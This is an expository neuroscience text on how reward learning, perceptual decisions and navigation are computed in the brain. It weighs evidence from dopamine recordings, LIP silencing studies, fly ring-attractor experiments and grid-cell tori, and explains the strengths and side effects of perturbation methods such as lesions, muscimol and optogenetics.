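In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested how the time between trials affects how quickly mice learn. Mice needed 94 pairings of a tone and sugar water before they licked in anticipation when trials were about a minute apart, but only 8.8 when trials were ten minutes apart. They learned about ten times as much from each pairing with the longer interval, so total training time stayed about the same. The dopamine response to the tone scaled similarly,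 appearing after 36 pairings with the shorter interval and 3.6 with the longer one.

The number of rewards mice needed to learn the association depended on the time between rewards rather than the time between tones. When only half the tones led to a reward, mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94. ANCCR predicts this because it updates the association only when a reward arrives, and each update accounts for all the time since the last one. In standard TD learning, the modeller chooses the learning rate.

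This is the best evidence for learning backwards, but it does not rule out TD learning. A TD model whose learning rate was adjusted for the time between rewards fitted the licking almost as well, although it got the final size of the dopamine response wrong. Burke and colleagues object that nothing in TD learning justifies the adjustment. The rule predicted that mice would learn in 1.3 trials when the trials were an hour apart, but they took 3.6.

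### How far the account passes the four tests

TD learning's main strength is that it specifies its intermediate quantities and steps, and there is evidence for one of those steps. Eshel and colleagues (2015) found that when mice expected a reward, their dopamine responses to rewards of different sizes all fell by about the same amount, as if the brain subtracted the prediction. Activating neighbouring inhibitory neurons had a similar effect, and silencing them weakened the effect of expectation. But ANCCR also involves subtraction, and nobody has traced the whole calculation of either algorithm through the brain.

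The basic pattern holds across individuals and across monkeys, rats, mice and people. Predictions for new situations are less reliable because they depend on which states the modeller assumes. Experiments that manipulate dopamine have given mixed results. Adding dopamine reversed blocking as predicted, but suppressing dopamine did not prevent learning when the standard model predicted that it would.

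Perturbations are also hard to interpret if dopamine affects behaviour directly. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) reports that when extra rewards weakened the link between a cue and its reward, anticipatory responses followed the dopamine signal rather than the value of the cue. A change in licking during stimulation of dopamine neurons may therefore not reflect learning. Steinberg's rats received no stimulation in the final test, so they must have learned something.

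It is well established that many dopamine neurons fire more when events turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse, and that such bursts can cause learning. Researchers have not settled whether the brain learns forwards from cues, backwards from rewards, or both. Qian and colleagues offer one way to test this with their model, which predicts that if the extra water came sooner after its own odour, the dopamine response to the original odour would fall further. If mice treat the two odours as alike, the timing of the extra water should matter much less, because every reward would still follow an odour.

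## Silencing and stimulating neurons to find out what they do

Experiments that change neural activity often give mixed results, as they did with dopamine, partly because every method has unintended effects.

### The methods and their side effects

A lesion is permanent damage to a region. Cutting or burning the tissue also severs fibres that only pass through it, so experimenters often inject a toxin that kills cell bodies and spares those fibres. The rest of the brain has days or weeks to adjust to the damage before experimenters test the animal.

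Drugs can silence a brain region for a few hours. The usual choice, muscimol, mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. It spares fibres passing through the region, but spreads through several millimetres of tissue and affects every type of neuron there. In chemogenetics, experimenters use a virus to give neurons an artificial receptor, then inject a drug that activates the receptor and quietens those neurons. The drug may also act elsewhere in the body.

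In microstimulation, an electrode passes a tiny current into the tissue. The experimenter controls the timing to the millisecond but not which cells respond. The current excites fibres as well as cell bodies, and the resulting spikes can travel in both directions along a fibre and activate distant areas.

Optogenetics is just as fast and can target one type of neuron. But a flash of light usually drives many cells at once, which rarely happens naturally, and strong light warms the tissue. Holographic stimulation is more selective. Experimenters first film neurons to see what each responds to, then split an infrared laser into many spots and aim each spot at one chosen cell. They can usually reach only dozens of cells at a time, mostly in the upper layers of the cortex, and some light spills onto neighbouring cells.

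However precisely an experimenter targets a neuron, its synapses pass the disturbance on to others.

### Accumulating evidence to a bound

The longest argument over what such experiments prove concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the monkey's parietal cortex. In the standard task, a monkey watches a cloud of dots. Some move together, left or right, and the rest move at random. The monkey reports the overall direction by looking at one of two targets.

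The leading model of this decision resembles the click-counting device that keeps a running difference, with noise and a stopping rule added. Let *x* be the evidence so far, positive for right and negative for left. In each short time step Δ*t* it changes by

Δ*x* = μΔ*t* + noise

The drift μ depends on the strength and direction of the motion. The noise has an average of zero and a variance of σ²Δ*t*. The monkey decides once *x* reaches a bound, at +*B* for right or −*B* for left.

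Suppose the dots move right, μ is 1 per second, σ is 1 and *B* is 1. In steps of a tenth of a second, the drift adds 0.1 each time and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.3. One decision might go like this:

| Time (seconds) | Drift | Noise | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.0 |

After 0.4 seconds, the monkey chooses right. With noise of −0.4, −0.2, −0.5 and −0.3, the same dots would take *x* to −1 and produce an error. Over many decisions, the model is correct 88 per cent of the time and takes an average of 0.76 seconds. If *B* is 2, it is correct 98 per cent of the time but takes an average of 1.93 seconds, so the equation explains why careful decisions are slower.

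Michael Shadlen and William Newsome found neurons in LIP whose activity looked like *x*. Each neuron responds when the monkey plans to look at a particular place, so the experimenters put one target there. While the monkey watched the dots, the neuron's average firing rate ramped up if the evidence favoured that target and down if it favoured the other, more steeply for stronger motion. The rate also reached about the same level just before the eye movement, however hard the decision was, as if it had hit a bound (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2016, *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*).

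### Ramps or steps

A neuron's firing rate, averaged across trials, can ramp up gradually even if it doesn't on any single trial. For example, if the rate jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second once in each of four trials, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds respectively, the average rises from 20 to 25, 30, 35 and then 40 at those times.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tested this possibility by fitting two models to the spikes of 40 LIP neurons on single trials. In one model, the firing rate drifted with noise until it reached an upper bound. In the other, it jumped once, up or down, at a random time. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better and more accurately predicted how the variability of firing changed during a trial.

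Zylberberg and Shadlen thought the comparison was unfair because the ramping model had no lower bound. When the dots moved strongly away from a neuron's target, the model's firing rate fell almost to zero and stayed there. Real LIP neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second, so every late spike counted heavily against the ramping model. Zylberberg and Shadlen then simulated neurons that ramped. The published method correctly identified ramps in 31 of 32 simulated datasets, but it strongly favoured steps when they added 10 spikes per second throughout.

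*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics*, a later paper from the group that proposed steps, partly accepted the criticism. With a more realistic model of spiking, stepping was still favoured in more neurons than ramping was. But a ramping model with a baseline firing rate and a curved relation between *x* and firing did about as well as stepping, and the two kinds of model were hard to tell apart.

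Recording more neurons helped more than improving the statistics. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that experimenters had struggled to record many LIP neurons that respond to the same target at once, because neighbouring neurons respond to different places. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used Neuropixels probes to record up to 203 LIP neurons simultaneously in two monkeys, and combined their activity into one weighted sum. On single trials this sum wandered up and down instead of rising smoothly. Its variance grew with time, and its values at different moments were correlated much as the equation predicts.

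This is good evidence that the population carries a signal like *x*. It doesn't rule out steps in single neurons, because many neurons that jump at different times within one trial could together produce a gradual signal, as Latimer and colleagues pointed out. Steinemann and colleagues also fitted the monkeys' behaviour with two totals racing to a bound, one for each direction, instead of one running difference. The noise in the two totals had a correlation of −0.71. At −1, the noise in one would mirror the noise in the other, and a single difference could replace the two totals.

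No single set of neurons holds the total throughout a decision, either. In *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, So and Shadlen (2022) found that when a monkey moved its eyes partway through a decision, the active neurons passed the information to those that represented the target's new position. In a September 2026 preprint, *Behavioral demands organize a decision process*, So, Zylberberg and Shadlen trained monkeys to look at a neutral target once they had decided, and to report the direction only later. LIP represented the end of the decision and its content separately but in a coordinated way. Earlier studies may have found a single signal partly because the monkeys reported both with one eye movement.

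### What happens when LIP goes silent

If LIP accumulates the evidence, silencing it should impair the decision. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* by silencing LIP with muscimol in two monkeys. They compared the effect with that of silencing the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion and supplies evidence to the decision.

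Before silencing either area, the researchers measured how closely its firing followed the monkey's choices when the stimulus stayed the same. An observer who saw a typical LIP neuron's firing on two such trials, one ending in each choice, could tell which was which 70 per cent of the time. For MT the figure was 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. Judging by correlation alone, LIP seemed much more important to the choice than MT.

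Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent over six sessions, and sensitivity recovered when the experimenters moved the dots to a part of the screen that the silenced cells did not cover. Silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by only 3.7 per cent over 21 sessions, which could easily have been chance, and did not make the monkeys favour either target. Recordings confirmed that the injections had silenced the LIP neurons. The injections also affected another task, in which the monkeys chose freely between two remembered targets. They chose the one on the affected side about 9 percentage points less often. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's signals may result from feedback from other areas or from long training.

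Shadlen's group replied in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022). They first mapped the relevant part of LIP in each of four monkeys, then silenced about one and a half times the volume that Katz's group had, using muscimol in three monkeys and chemogenetics in the fourth. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

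In the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions with a clear bias, they were right about 60 per cent of the time when the evidence favoured that side, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when it favoured the other side. The bias had nearly gone within about 500 trials, although the tissue was still silenced. It also shrank from session to session in the three monkeys given muscimol. Two monkeys still neglected treats on the affected side at the end of a session, so they had compensated for the loss only in the trained task.

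Jeurissen and colleagues concluded that "causation does not imply necessity". Other areas can carry similar signals, and the brain seems to switch to them quickly. But Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and across their sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that Katz's smaller injections left enough of LIP working to hide the effect, or that the conspicuous motion let the monkeys decide without accumulating evidence. Repeating Katz's task with larger injections would help distinguish these explanations.

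The bias shows convincingly that LIP contributes to decisions, but it is only weak evidence that LIP keeps a running total of the evidence. Silencing LIP on one side of the brain would bias choices if its neurons held the running total for one of the targets. It would also bias choices if the neurons only made that target seem more worth looking at, which could also explain the bias Katz found in free choices. A drop in sensitivity to the evidence would be more informative, but Jeurissen and colleagues did not find one consistently across monkeys.

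### When an effect misleads

Silencing a region can also impair a behaviour that doesn't depend on it. Male zebra finches learn one song and repeat it almost identically for life. A region called HVC is essential for the song's timing and receives excitatory input from another region, NIf. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports that silencing NIf with the drug muscimol made the birds' songs collapse within about 20 minutes into something like the babbling of young birds. The song doesn't depend on NIf, but this result alone would suggest that NIf helps to produce it.

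But after the researchers permanently destroyed birds' NIf, the birds did not sing for two days, and their song was normal when they resumed. They therefore could not have relearned it by practising.

To find out what happened in those two days, the researchers destroyed NIf on one side in other birds while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped sharply, and the first songs afterwards were often distorted. Over the following hours, spontaneous activity returned. By the second day the song was back to normal, and HVC's activity during singing had largely regained its old pattern. A model of HVC behaved similarly when each neuron adjusted its own excitability after losing input. NIf therefore seems to have kept HVC excitable enough to work, but not to have supplied the song itself.

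Otchy and colleagues found a similar result in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, which each rat did with its own sequence of paw movements. Silencing the motor cortex with muscimol, or briefly stimulating it with light, disrupted the movements, but rats with motor cortex lesions performed them normally when first tested days later. One rat went through both procedures, and only the temporary one impaired its movements.

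Recovery can also mislead. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons in HVC itself. By the tenth day the song no longer resembled the original, but it later recovered, although the neurons stayed muted and HVC's activity returned only partly to normal. This recovery does not mean that those neurons do nothing in an intact bird. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesions, describes recovery in which either of two brain areas can take over if the other is lost. Monkeys recover their eye movements after permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, but not after damage to both.

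### Recovery as a clue to organisation

In mice, recovery helped researchers work out how two parts of a circuit were connected. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied mice that had to remember for a second or so which way to lick. During the delay, neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres fire in a pattern that predicts the coming movement. The two hemispheres might hold the plan in three ways, which predict different results:

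| Arrangement | Briefly silence one hemisphere | Cut the fibres between them |
|---|---|---|
| Each holds the plan without help from the other | That side loses the plan | Both keep it |
| Each holds the plan and can restore the other | That side recovers the plan | Both keep it |
| The plan depends on a loop through both | Both lose the plan | Both lose it |

When the researchers silenced one hemisphere with light, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both hemispheres, the pattern did not recover. After they cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the hemispheres, each side could still maintain the plan. Only the middle row fits all these results.

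The researchers recorded neural activity as it recovered and compared several perturbations. If they had only silenced one hemisphere and measured where the mouse licked, they would have learned little and might have concluded that the premotor cortex was unnecessary.

Later work extended the circuit to the superior colliculus, which exchanges signals with the premotor cortex. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* found that briefly disturbing the colliculus could bias premotor activity long after the disturbance ended. The other areas evidently did not correct this bias the way one premotor hemisphere corrects the other. But none of these experiments explains how a hemisphere holds the plan.

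### Changing what an animal perceives

Stimulation can test whether activity is enough to cause a perception. Some of the best-known tests come from the face patches, small regions of the monkey's temporal cortex where most neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained monkeys to report whether a noisy picture showed a face. Stimulating clusters of face-selective neurons made the monkeys report faces more often, and the effect was larger where the neurons were more selective.

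Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) had monkeys judge whether two pictures shown one after the other were the same. Stimulating a face patch while one of the pictures was shown made identical faces look different. Stimulation had no effect on the perception of many other objects, but it did affect some with a face-like shape, such as apples. It also changed the perception of certain objects that did not normally activate that patch. Stimulation can therefore alter a perception to which the stimulated neurons do not normally contribute.

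To find out what face-patch neurons compute, Chang and Tsao (2017) instead used a precise model. They described each face with 50 numbers for its shape and appearance, and found that a typical neuron's response depended on a weighted sum of those numbers. The model predicted that very different faces would produce the same response in a neuron if their weighted sums matched, and recordings confirmed this.

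Holographic stimulation lets experimenters test how few neurons are enough to change behaviour. The smallest number reported in the mouse's visual cortex is two. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick for one striped pattern and not another, then looked for neurons that tended to set off a larger group of neurons that were active during the task. Stimulating two such neurons improved the mice's performance. The behaviour probably depended on the larger group that those two activated, so the result doesn't show that two neurons represent the pattern.

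Dalgleish and colleagues (2020) trained mice to report the stimulation of neurons in the part of the cortex that serves the whiskers. The mice needed about 14 active neurons to detect it, and fewer after more training. They may have learned to notice activity that their brains would normally ignore.

Holographic stimulation can also test how neurons affect one another. Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, studied illusory bars, which people see when surrounding shapes imply edges that are not there. They identified neurons in mouse V1 that responded to an illusory bar but not to the separate shapes. Activating these neurons while the screen was blank recreated much of the activity that an illusory bar normally causes in V1. This suggests that connections within V1 help fill in the missing edge, though it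 doesn't show that the mice saw one.

### What a part does, as well as whether it matters

Hu and colleagues distinguish whether changing a part changes the outcome (causal relevance) from what operation the part performs (causal role). They recommend stating the proposed operation first, then working out which quantities a perturbation should change and which it should leave unchanged.

The accumulation model is precise enough for this. Suppose stimulating one area adds 0.5 per second to the drift, and stimulating another adds 0.5 to the total once, at the start. After one second, both have raised *x* by 0.5, so an experiment that tested only that duration could not tell them apart. After two seconds, the extra drift has raised *x* by 1, while the single addition has still raised it by 0.5.

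Monkeys show roughly this contrast. Stimulating MT affects the speed and direction of choices as if it added motion to the screen. Stimulating LIP causes a smaller bias, and the changes in response time fit a shift in the accumulated total. Katz and colleagues object that the current may have activated connected areas, and that the results also fit explanations other than accumulation.

Perturbing the superior colliculus seems to change a different part of the model. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* proposed that the colliculus detects when the signal from LIP reaches the bound. If so, silencing one side of the colliculus should act like raising the bound for choices towards the opposite side, without changing the bound for other choices. Silencing one side with muscimol changed the monkeys' choices and response times as if that bound had risen by 31.9 per cent.

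An equally specific test of LIP would be to silence it briefly while the dots are still moving, like wiping a store in the click-counting device. If only LIP holds the total, evidence from before the silencing should no longer affect the choice. If other areas hold copies, that evidence should still affect the choice, and LIP's activity should return to its earlier course once the silencing ends, as it did in the mouse's premotor cortex.

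## Two circuits that track direction and position

The fruit fly has a circuit that tracks its heading, the direction it faces. Experimenters have erased the heading this circuit was holding and written in another, which is close to wiping a store in the click-counting device. The heading circuit is probably the clearest success so far in explaining how a brain computes. Theorists described the algorithm about twenty years before anyone could look for it in a fly, and recordings, perturbations and wiring have since supported it. A related theory explains how cells in the rat's brain track position, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from recordings.

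### Adding up turns

An animal can keep track of its heading in darkness by adding up its own turns, which is a simple form of path integration. In each short time step Δ*t*,

new heading = old heading + ωΔ*t*

where ω is the turning speed. A turn at 90 degrees per second for half a second changes the heading by 45 degrees. Errors also add up. An animal that overestimates every turn by 2 per cent will be wrong by 72 degrees after ten full circles in the same direction, so it needs landmarks to correct itself.

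Rats have head direction cells, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular direction, even in the dark. In the mid-1990s, theorists proposed that a network called a ring attractor could produce this activity. Its neurons are connected as if arranged in a ring by preferred heading. Each neuron excites those with similar preferences and inhibits the others. Neurons whose preferred headings are close to the current one therefore keep one another active and silence the rest, and this single "bump" of activity persists after the input that started it has gone. The connections are the same all the way round, so the bump can sit at any angle.

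A ring of six neurons is enough to show how this works. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, analysed rings in which the connection between two of *N* neurons depends on the difference Δ between their preferred headings:

*w*(Δ) = (*J*ᴇ cos Δ + *J*ɪ)/*N*

Suppose *J*ᴇ is 4, *J*ɪ is −1 and the six preferred headings are 60 degrees apart. Each neuron then excites itself with strength 1/2 and its immediate neighbours with strength 1/6. It inhibits the neurons two places away with strength 1/2 and the one opposite with strength 5/6. (In a real brain, each "neuron" could be a group of cells with the same preference.) Every neuron also receives a constant input of 10, and any neuron whose total input is negative stays silent.

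If the 0° neuron fires at 30 and its two neighbours at 15, the 0° neuron receives 10 from the constant input, 15 from itself and 2.5 from each neighbour, for a total of 30. Each neighbour receives 10 from the constant input, 7.5 from itself and 5 from the 0° neuron, and the other neighbour subtracts 7.5, for a total of 15. The other three neurons get negative totals. The pattern reproduces itself, so the ring can hold it indefinitely. The ring can also hold the rates 10, 30 and 20, whose population vector points to 11°.

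Two more populations of neurons move the bump. Each copies the bump and sends the copy one place around the ring, one population clockwise and the other anticlockwise. While the animal stays still, their effects balance. During a turn, one population becomes more active and the other less, so the neurons just ahead of the bump gain excitation and those just behind lose it. In the table, each step of a turn adds 5 to the neuron at the leading edge and subtracts 5 from the one at the trailing edge.

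| Step | −60° neuron | 0° neuron | 60° neuron | 120° neuron | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 15 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0° |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 11° |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 21° |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30° |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 39° |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 49° |
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 60° |

The ring can sustain the activity in any row of the table without further input, so the bump stays where it is when the turn ends. Turning twice as fast pushes the bump twice as hard and moves it about twice as far in the same time. The ring therefore adds up turning speed over time, as the task requires.

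A separate visual input uses landmarks to correct the drift. If the bump has drifted to 40 degrees but the view matches a heading of 20, this input favours neurons for headings near 20, and the bump moves back.

### Watching the bump

In the fly, the ring is visible under a microscope. The ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain, contains the dendrites (input branches) of a few dozen "compass neurons". Each neuron's dendrites occupy one wedge of the doughnut. For *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman held flies by the head over a floating ball and used calcium imaging to film activity in all 16 wedges as the flies walked. When a fly turned, it rotated the ball, and the experimenters moved the scene around the fly to match.

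All 15 flies that saw a single bright stripe had one bump, about 82 degrees wide, which moved around the ellipsoid body as the fly turned. A scene with several features still produced only one bump, of about the same width, and so did a scene with two identical stripes. This suggests that the bump was not simply an image of what the fly saw. The angle between the bump and the stripe also differed from fly to fly, so a given wedge did not correspond to the same stripe position in every fly.

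When the experimenters suddenly shifted the stripe, the bump moved to match, sometimes after a delay. When they made the scene turn faster or slower than the fly, the bump usually followed the scene. In complete darkness, it followed the fly's own turns, with errors that grew over time. When a fly stood still in the dark, the bump's position sometimes persisted for more than 30 seconds, roughly a hundred times longer than the fading glow of the calcium indicator could explain.

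The theory predicts these properties, but on their own they don't rule out the possibility that the compass neurons merely receive a copy of a heading stored elsewhere.

### Writing in a new heading

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used optogenetics to test whether the compass neurons only copy a heading from another circuit. They aimed a laser at one part of the ring. As a new bump of activity formed there, the old one faded and disappeared. When the laser went off, the new bump settled to a natural size and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the neurons were only copying a heading, the old bump should have come back.

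The bump drifted gradually through neighbouring positions, as expected if neighbouring neurons excite one another. If the neurons only competed and the strongest won, the bump should sometimes have vanished and reappeared far away.

Kim and colleagues also estimated the shape of the connections. They lit one spot on the ring, then a second spot either 90 or 180 degrees away, and measured the laser power needed to make the bump jump there. A longer jump should need more power in a ring with broad, cosine-shaped connections, like the six-neuron example, but distance should not matter in a ring with narrow excitation and uniform inhibition. The power needed was about the same for both distances, which favours narrow excitation.

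These flies were tethered and flying rather than walking, and in darkness their bumps persisted but seldom followed their turns. Kim and colleagues suggest that the tether deprived the flies of normal feedback from the halteres, small organs that sense rotation. Replacing the bump had little effect on the flies' behaviour, so the experiment shows that the ring stores a heading but not that flies steer by it. Giraldo and colleagues (2018) found better evidence that flies do steer by it when they showed tethered flies an artificial sun. Normal flies each held an arbitrary angle to the sun, whereas flies with silenced compass neurons tended to fly straight towards it.

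### The neurons that push, and the wiring

The two shifting populations also turned out to exist. In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) studied neurons that carry the compass signal from the neighbouring protocerebral bridge back to the ellipsoid body, slightly displaced. Neurons on the left side of the bridge shift the signal clockwise, and those on the right shift it anticlockwise. During a left turn, the left-hand neurons fire more and should pull the bump clockwise. The bump therefore moves opposite to the fly's turn, as a compass needle does relative to its case when the case is turned.

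In ten flies walking in darkness, the difference in activity between the two populations correlated with turning speed, with an average correlation of 0.65. Single neurons fired on average 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns in the other. The same year, Green and colleagues reported that the bump followed turns in the dark less well when these neurons were silenced, and that stimulating a few of them moved the bump to the place predicted from the wiring.

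At that stage, researchers had partly inferred the wiring from which neurons had branches in the same place. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, stimulated one cell type and imaged another to test 70 possible connections in the central complex, the region that contains the ellipsoid body and the bridge. Turner-Evans and colleagues (2020) then traced the heading circuit's synapses with an electron microscope, and Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, did the same for every neuron in the central complex. The traced circuit contains the loops through the shifted neurons, the broad inhibition and the visual input that a ring attractor needs.

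It also has features that nobody had predicted. For instance, compass neurons connect directly to one another in several places. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (2020), which compares the fly with the locust, points out that textbook models use one set of neurons to keep the bump going and another to move it, whereas in both insects the shifting neurons do both jobs. The algorithm is still the same, but a modeller working from theory alone would have got the wiring wrong.

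Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, traced the three stages of neurons that carry visual signals, including those from landmarks, from the medulla, part of the visual system, to the compass. In one channel, each second-stage neuron collects signals from a particular horizontal direction, at any height. This would make it respond to a vertical stripe's horizontal position and ignore its height, much as Hubel and Wiesel explained simple cells by how their inputs line up. Other channels start from cells sensitive to the polarisation of skylight, which many insects use to navigate. Garner and colleagues confirmed some of these predictions with recordings.

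### A continuous angle from a few neurons

For years there was a good objection to calling the fly's circuit a ring attractor. The theory assumed very many neurons, but the fly's neurons have only a few distinct preferred headings. In a ring that small, the bump of activity should be able to rest only at certain positions. It should drift to the nearest one when the fly stops, stay there during turns too slow to push it out, and speed up and slow down as it travels round the ring.

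Noorman and colleagues showed that a small ring can avoid this if its connections have exactly the right strength. The six-neuron ring is one of their cases, and it works because *J*ᴇ is exactly 4. When the neurons at the two edges of the bump fire at 10 and 20, they excite themselves and inhibit each other just enough to keep the difference at 10. If *J*ᴇ is 3.6, the difference shrinks to 9, then 8.1, and so on until the two neurons fire equally. The bump slides back to the nearest neuron, so the ring can hold only six headings. It also cannot register a slow turn, because the bump slides back as fast as the turn pushes it.

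A ring of *N* neurons has *N* − 3 such settings. For six neurons they are 12, 4 and 2.4. The smallest ring that works with this type of connection has four neurons. Smaller rings are more fragile. For a given setting, the error in connection strength that a ring can tolerate and its resistance to noise both grow in proportion to its size.

Noorman and colleagues also imaged the compass neurons of flies walking in darkness. When the flies paused, their bumps showed no sign of drifting to particular angles, and in several flies the bump followed turns equally well wherever it was. Seelig and Jayaraman, however, had seen the bump fail to follow very small or slow turns, which is an expected sign of a coarse ring. Noorman and colleagues think the artificial conditions on the ball may explain some of these failures. No one knows whether flies tune their connections so finely. The real bump drifts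 less than the model predicts, and properties of the individual cells that the model leaves out may steady it.

### Grid cells and the torus

Grid cells are neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular pattern, like the corners of triangular tiles on a floor. Neighbouring grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation, and differ only in how far their pattern is shifted.

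The attractor theory of grid cells extends the ring to two dimensions. The neurons form a sheet, with nearby excitation and wider inhibition, and the animal's velocity pushes a bump of activity across it. The sheet has no edges, because neurons on the left connect to those on the right and neurons at the top to those at the bottom. If a module's spacing is 40 centimetres and the rat runs a metre along one of the grid's axes, the bump goes round two and a half times. Each cell therefore fires at regular intervals, and one module can't distinguish places 40 centimetres apart along that axis. A second module with a spacing of 60 centimetres would help, because the two together repeat only every 120 centimetres.

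Joining the left and right edges of a flexible sheet makes a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The theory therefore predicts that the joint activity of a module should lie on a torus. It is also possible to work out how many dimensions the torus should take up. In the standard description, used for example in *Hexagons all the way down* (2025), a cell's firing is the sum of three waves across the floor, in directions 60 degrees apart:

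*r*(**x**) = cos **k**₁·(**x** − **φ**) + cos **k**₂·(**x** − **φ**) + cos **k**₃·(**x** − **φ**)

Here **x** is the rat's position, **k**₁ to **k**₃ set the direction and spacing of the waves, and **φ** is the cell's own shift. Each wave is a mixture of one sine and one cosine that all cells in the module share, so every cell's activity is a mixture of the same six patterns.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested the prediction with Neuropixels probes in three rats. They recorded 7,671 units and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. They reduced the activity to six dimensions. To detect a torus without relying on how a plot looks, they then placed a small ball around each data point and grew the balls until they merged. Real holes in the data last longer during this process than gaps caused by sparse data.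 A torus should leave one connected piece, two separate loops (one around the doughnut's hole and one around its tube) and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had this signature, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

That result alone doesn't favour the attractor theory much. If all the cells in a module have the same repeating map, their joint activity will form a torus as the rat explores, whatever produces the maps. More demanding tests looked for the torus when the maps break down. On a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, the firing patterns of single cells became irregular, but the torus remained and each cell kept its place on it. During sleep, when the rat was not moving through space, the torus appeared in five of six modules in rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four of six in slow-wave sleep. Cells' positions on the torus shifted by an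 average of about 30 degrees between waking and sleep, compared with 136 degrees in shuffled data.

Models in which grid cells inherit their pattern from other cells do not predict this, because place cells, the most obvious source, change their relationships to one another in these conditions. Gardner and colleagues concluded that connections within the network keep its activity on the torus, though they allowed that inherited input may also contribute. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports the same torus in head-fixed mice that could only run forwards or backwards on a wheel.

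### What is missing in mammals

The most serious gap is in knowledge of how these cells are wired together in mammals. In 2017 the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* noted that nobody had definitive evidence of where a ring attractor might be in the rat's brain. In 2024 Noorman and colleagues wrote that it had still not been possible to measure how mammalian head direction cells connect to one another. The same is broadly true of grid cells, and their wiring cannot be inferred from their activity. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (2024) describes simulations in which connections arranged along a single line or ring, combined with sensory input, aligned grid cells as well as a two-dimensional sheet did, and the activity still formed a torus.

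The other gap is perturbation of particular cells. Kim's experiment works because an experimenter can see the ring and activate one part of it. Grid cells with neighbouring positions on the torus aren't laid out in that order in the brain, so an experimenter would first have to identify each cell's position on the torus and then stimulate a set with similar positions. Holographic stimulation could in principle do this, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that moves a grid module's activity to another point on the torus and tests whether it stays there. More specific predictions also need testing. *Continuous Bump Attractor Networks Require Explicit Error Coding for Gain Recalibration* (2024) argues that such a network can correct how far its bump moves for a given movement of the animal only if some neurons signal the difference between the bump's position and the position indicated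 by landmarks.

Work published in 2025 suggests that the bump does more than follow the animal. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025, *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*) found that shifting recorded spikes at random by a few tenths of a second destroyed the torus but hardly changed the hexagonal maps. The torus therefore depends on both the maps and brain rhythms that make many cells fire together. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) found that the position represented by grid cells sweeps ahead of the rat several times a second, alternating between left and right on successive cycles of the rhythm. A network that only added up velocity would not produce these sweeps. They could still be movements of a bump on an attractor, but then something besides the animal's own motion must be pushing it.

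### Why these circuits yielded

In *Reverse engineering neural circuits; success stories from computational neuroscience*, Mitchell (2026) interviewed the Oxford neuroscientist Timothy Behrens about a list Behrens had posted of systems where he thinks the field has made real progress. The list includes the fly's heading circuit, the rodent grid cell circuit and song learning in zebra finches. Behrens attributes these successes to the fact that the problems these systems solve involve few variables and are so basic to survival that evolution may have built the solutions into the wiring. He and Mitchell suspect that much more of the brain is like this than most people think.

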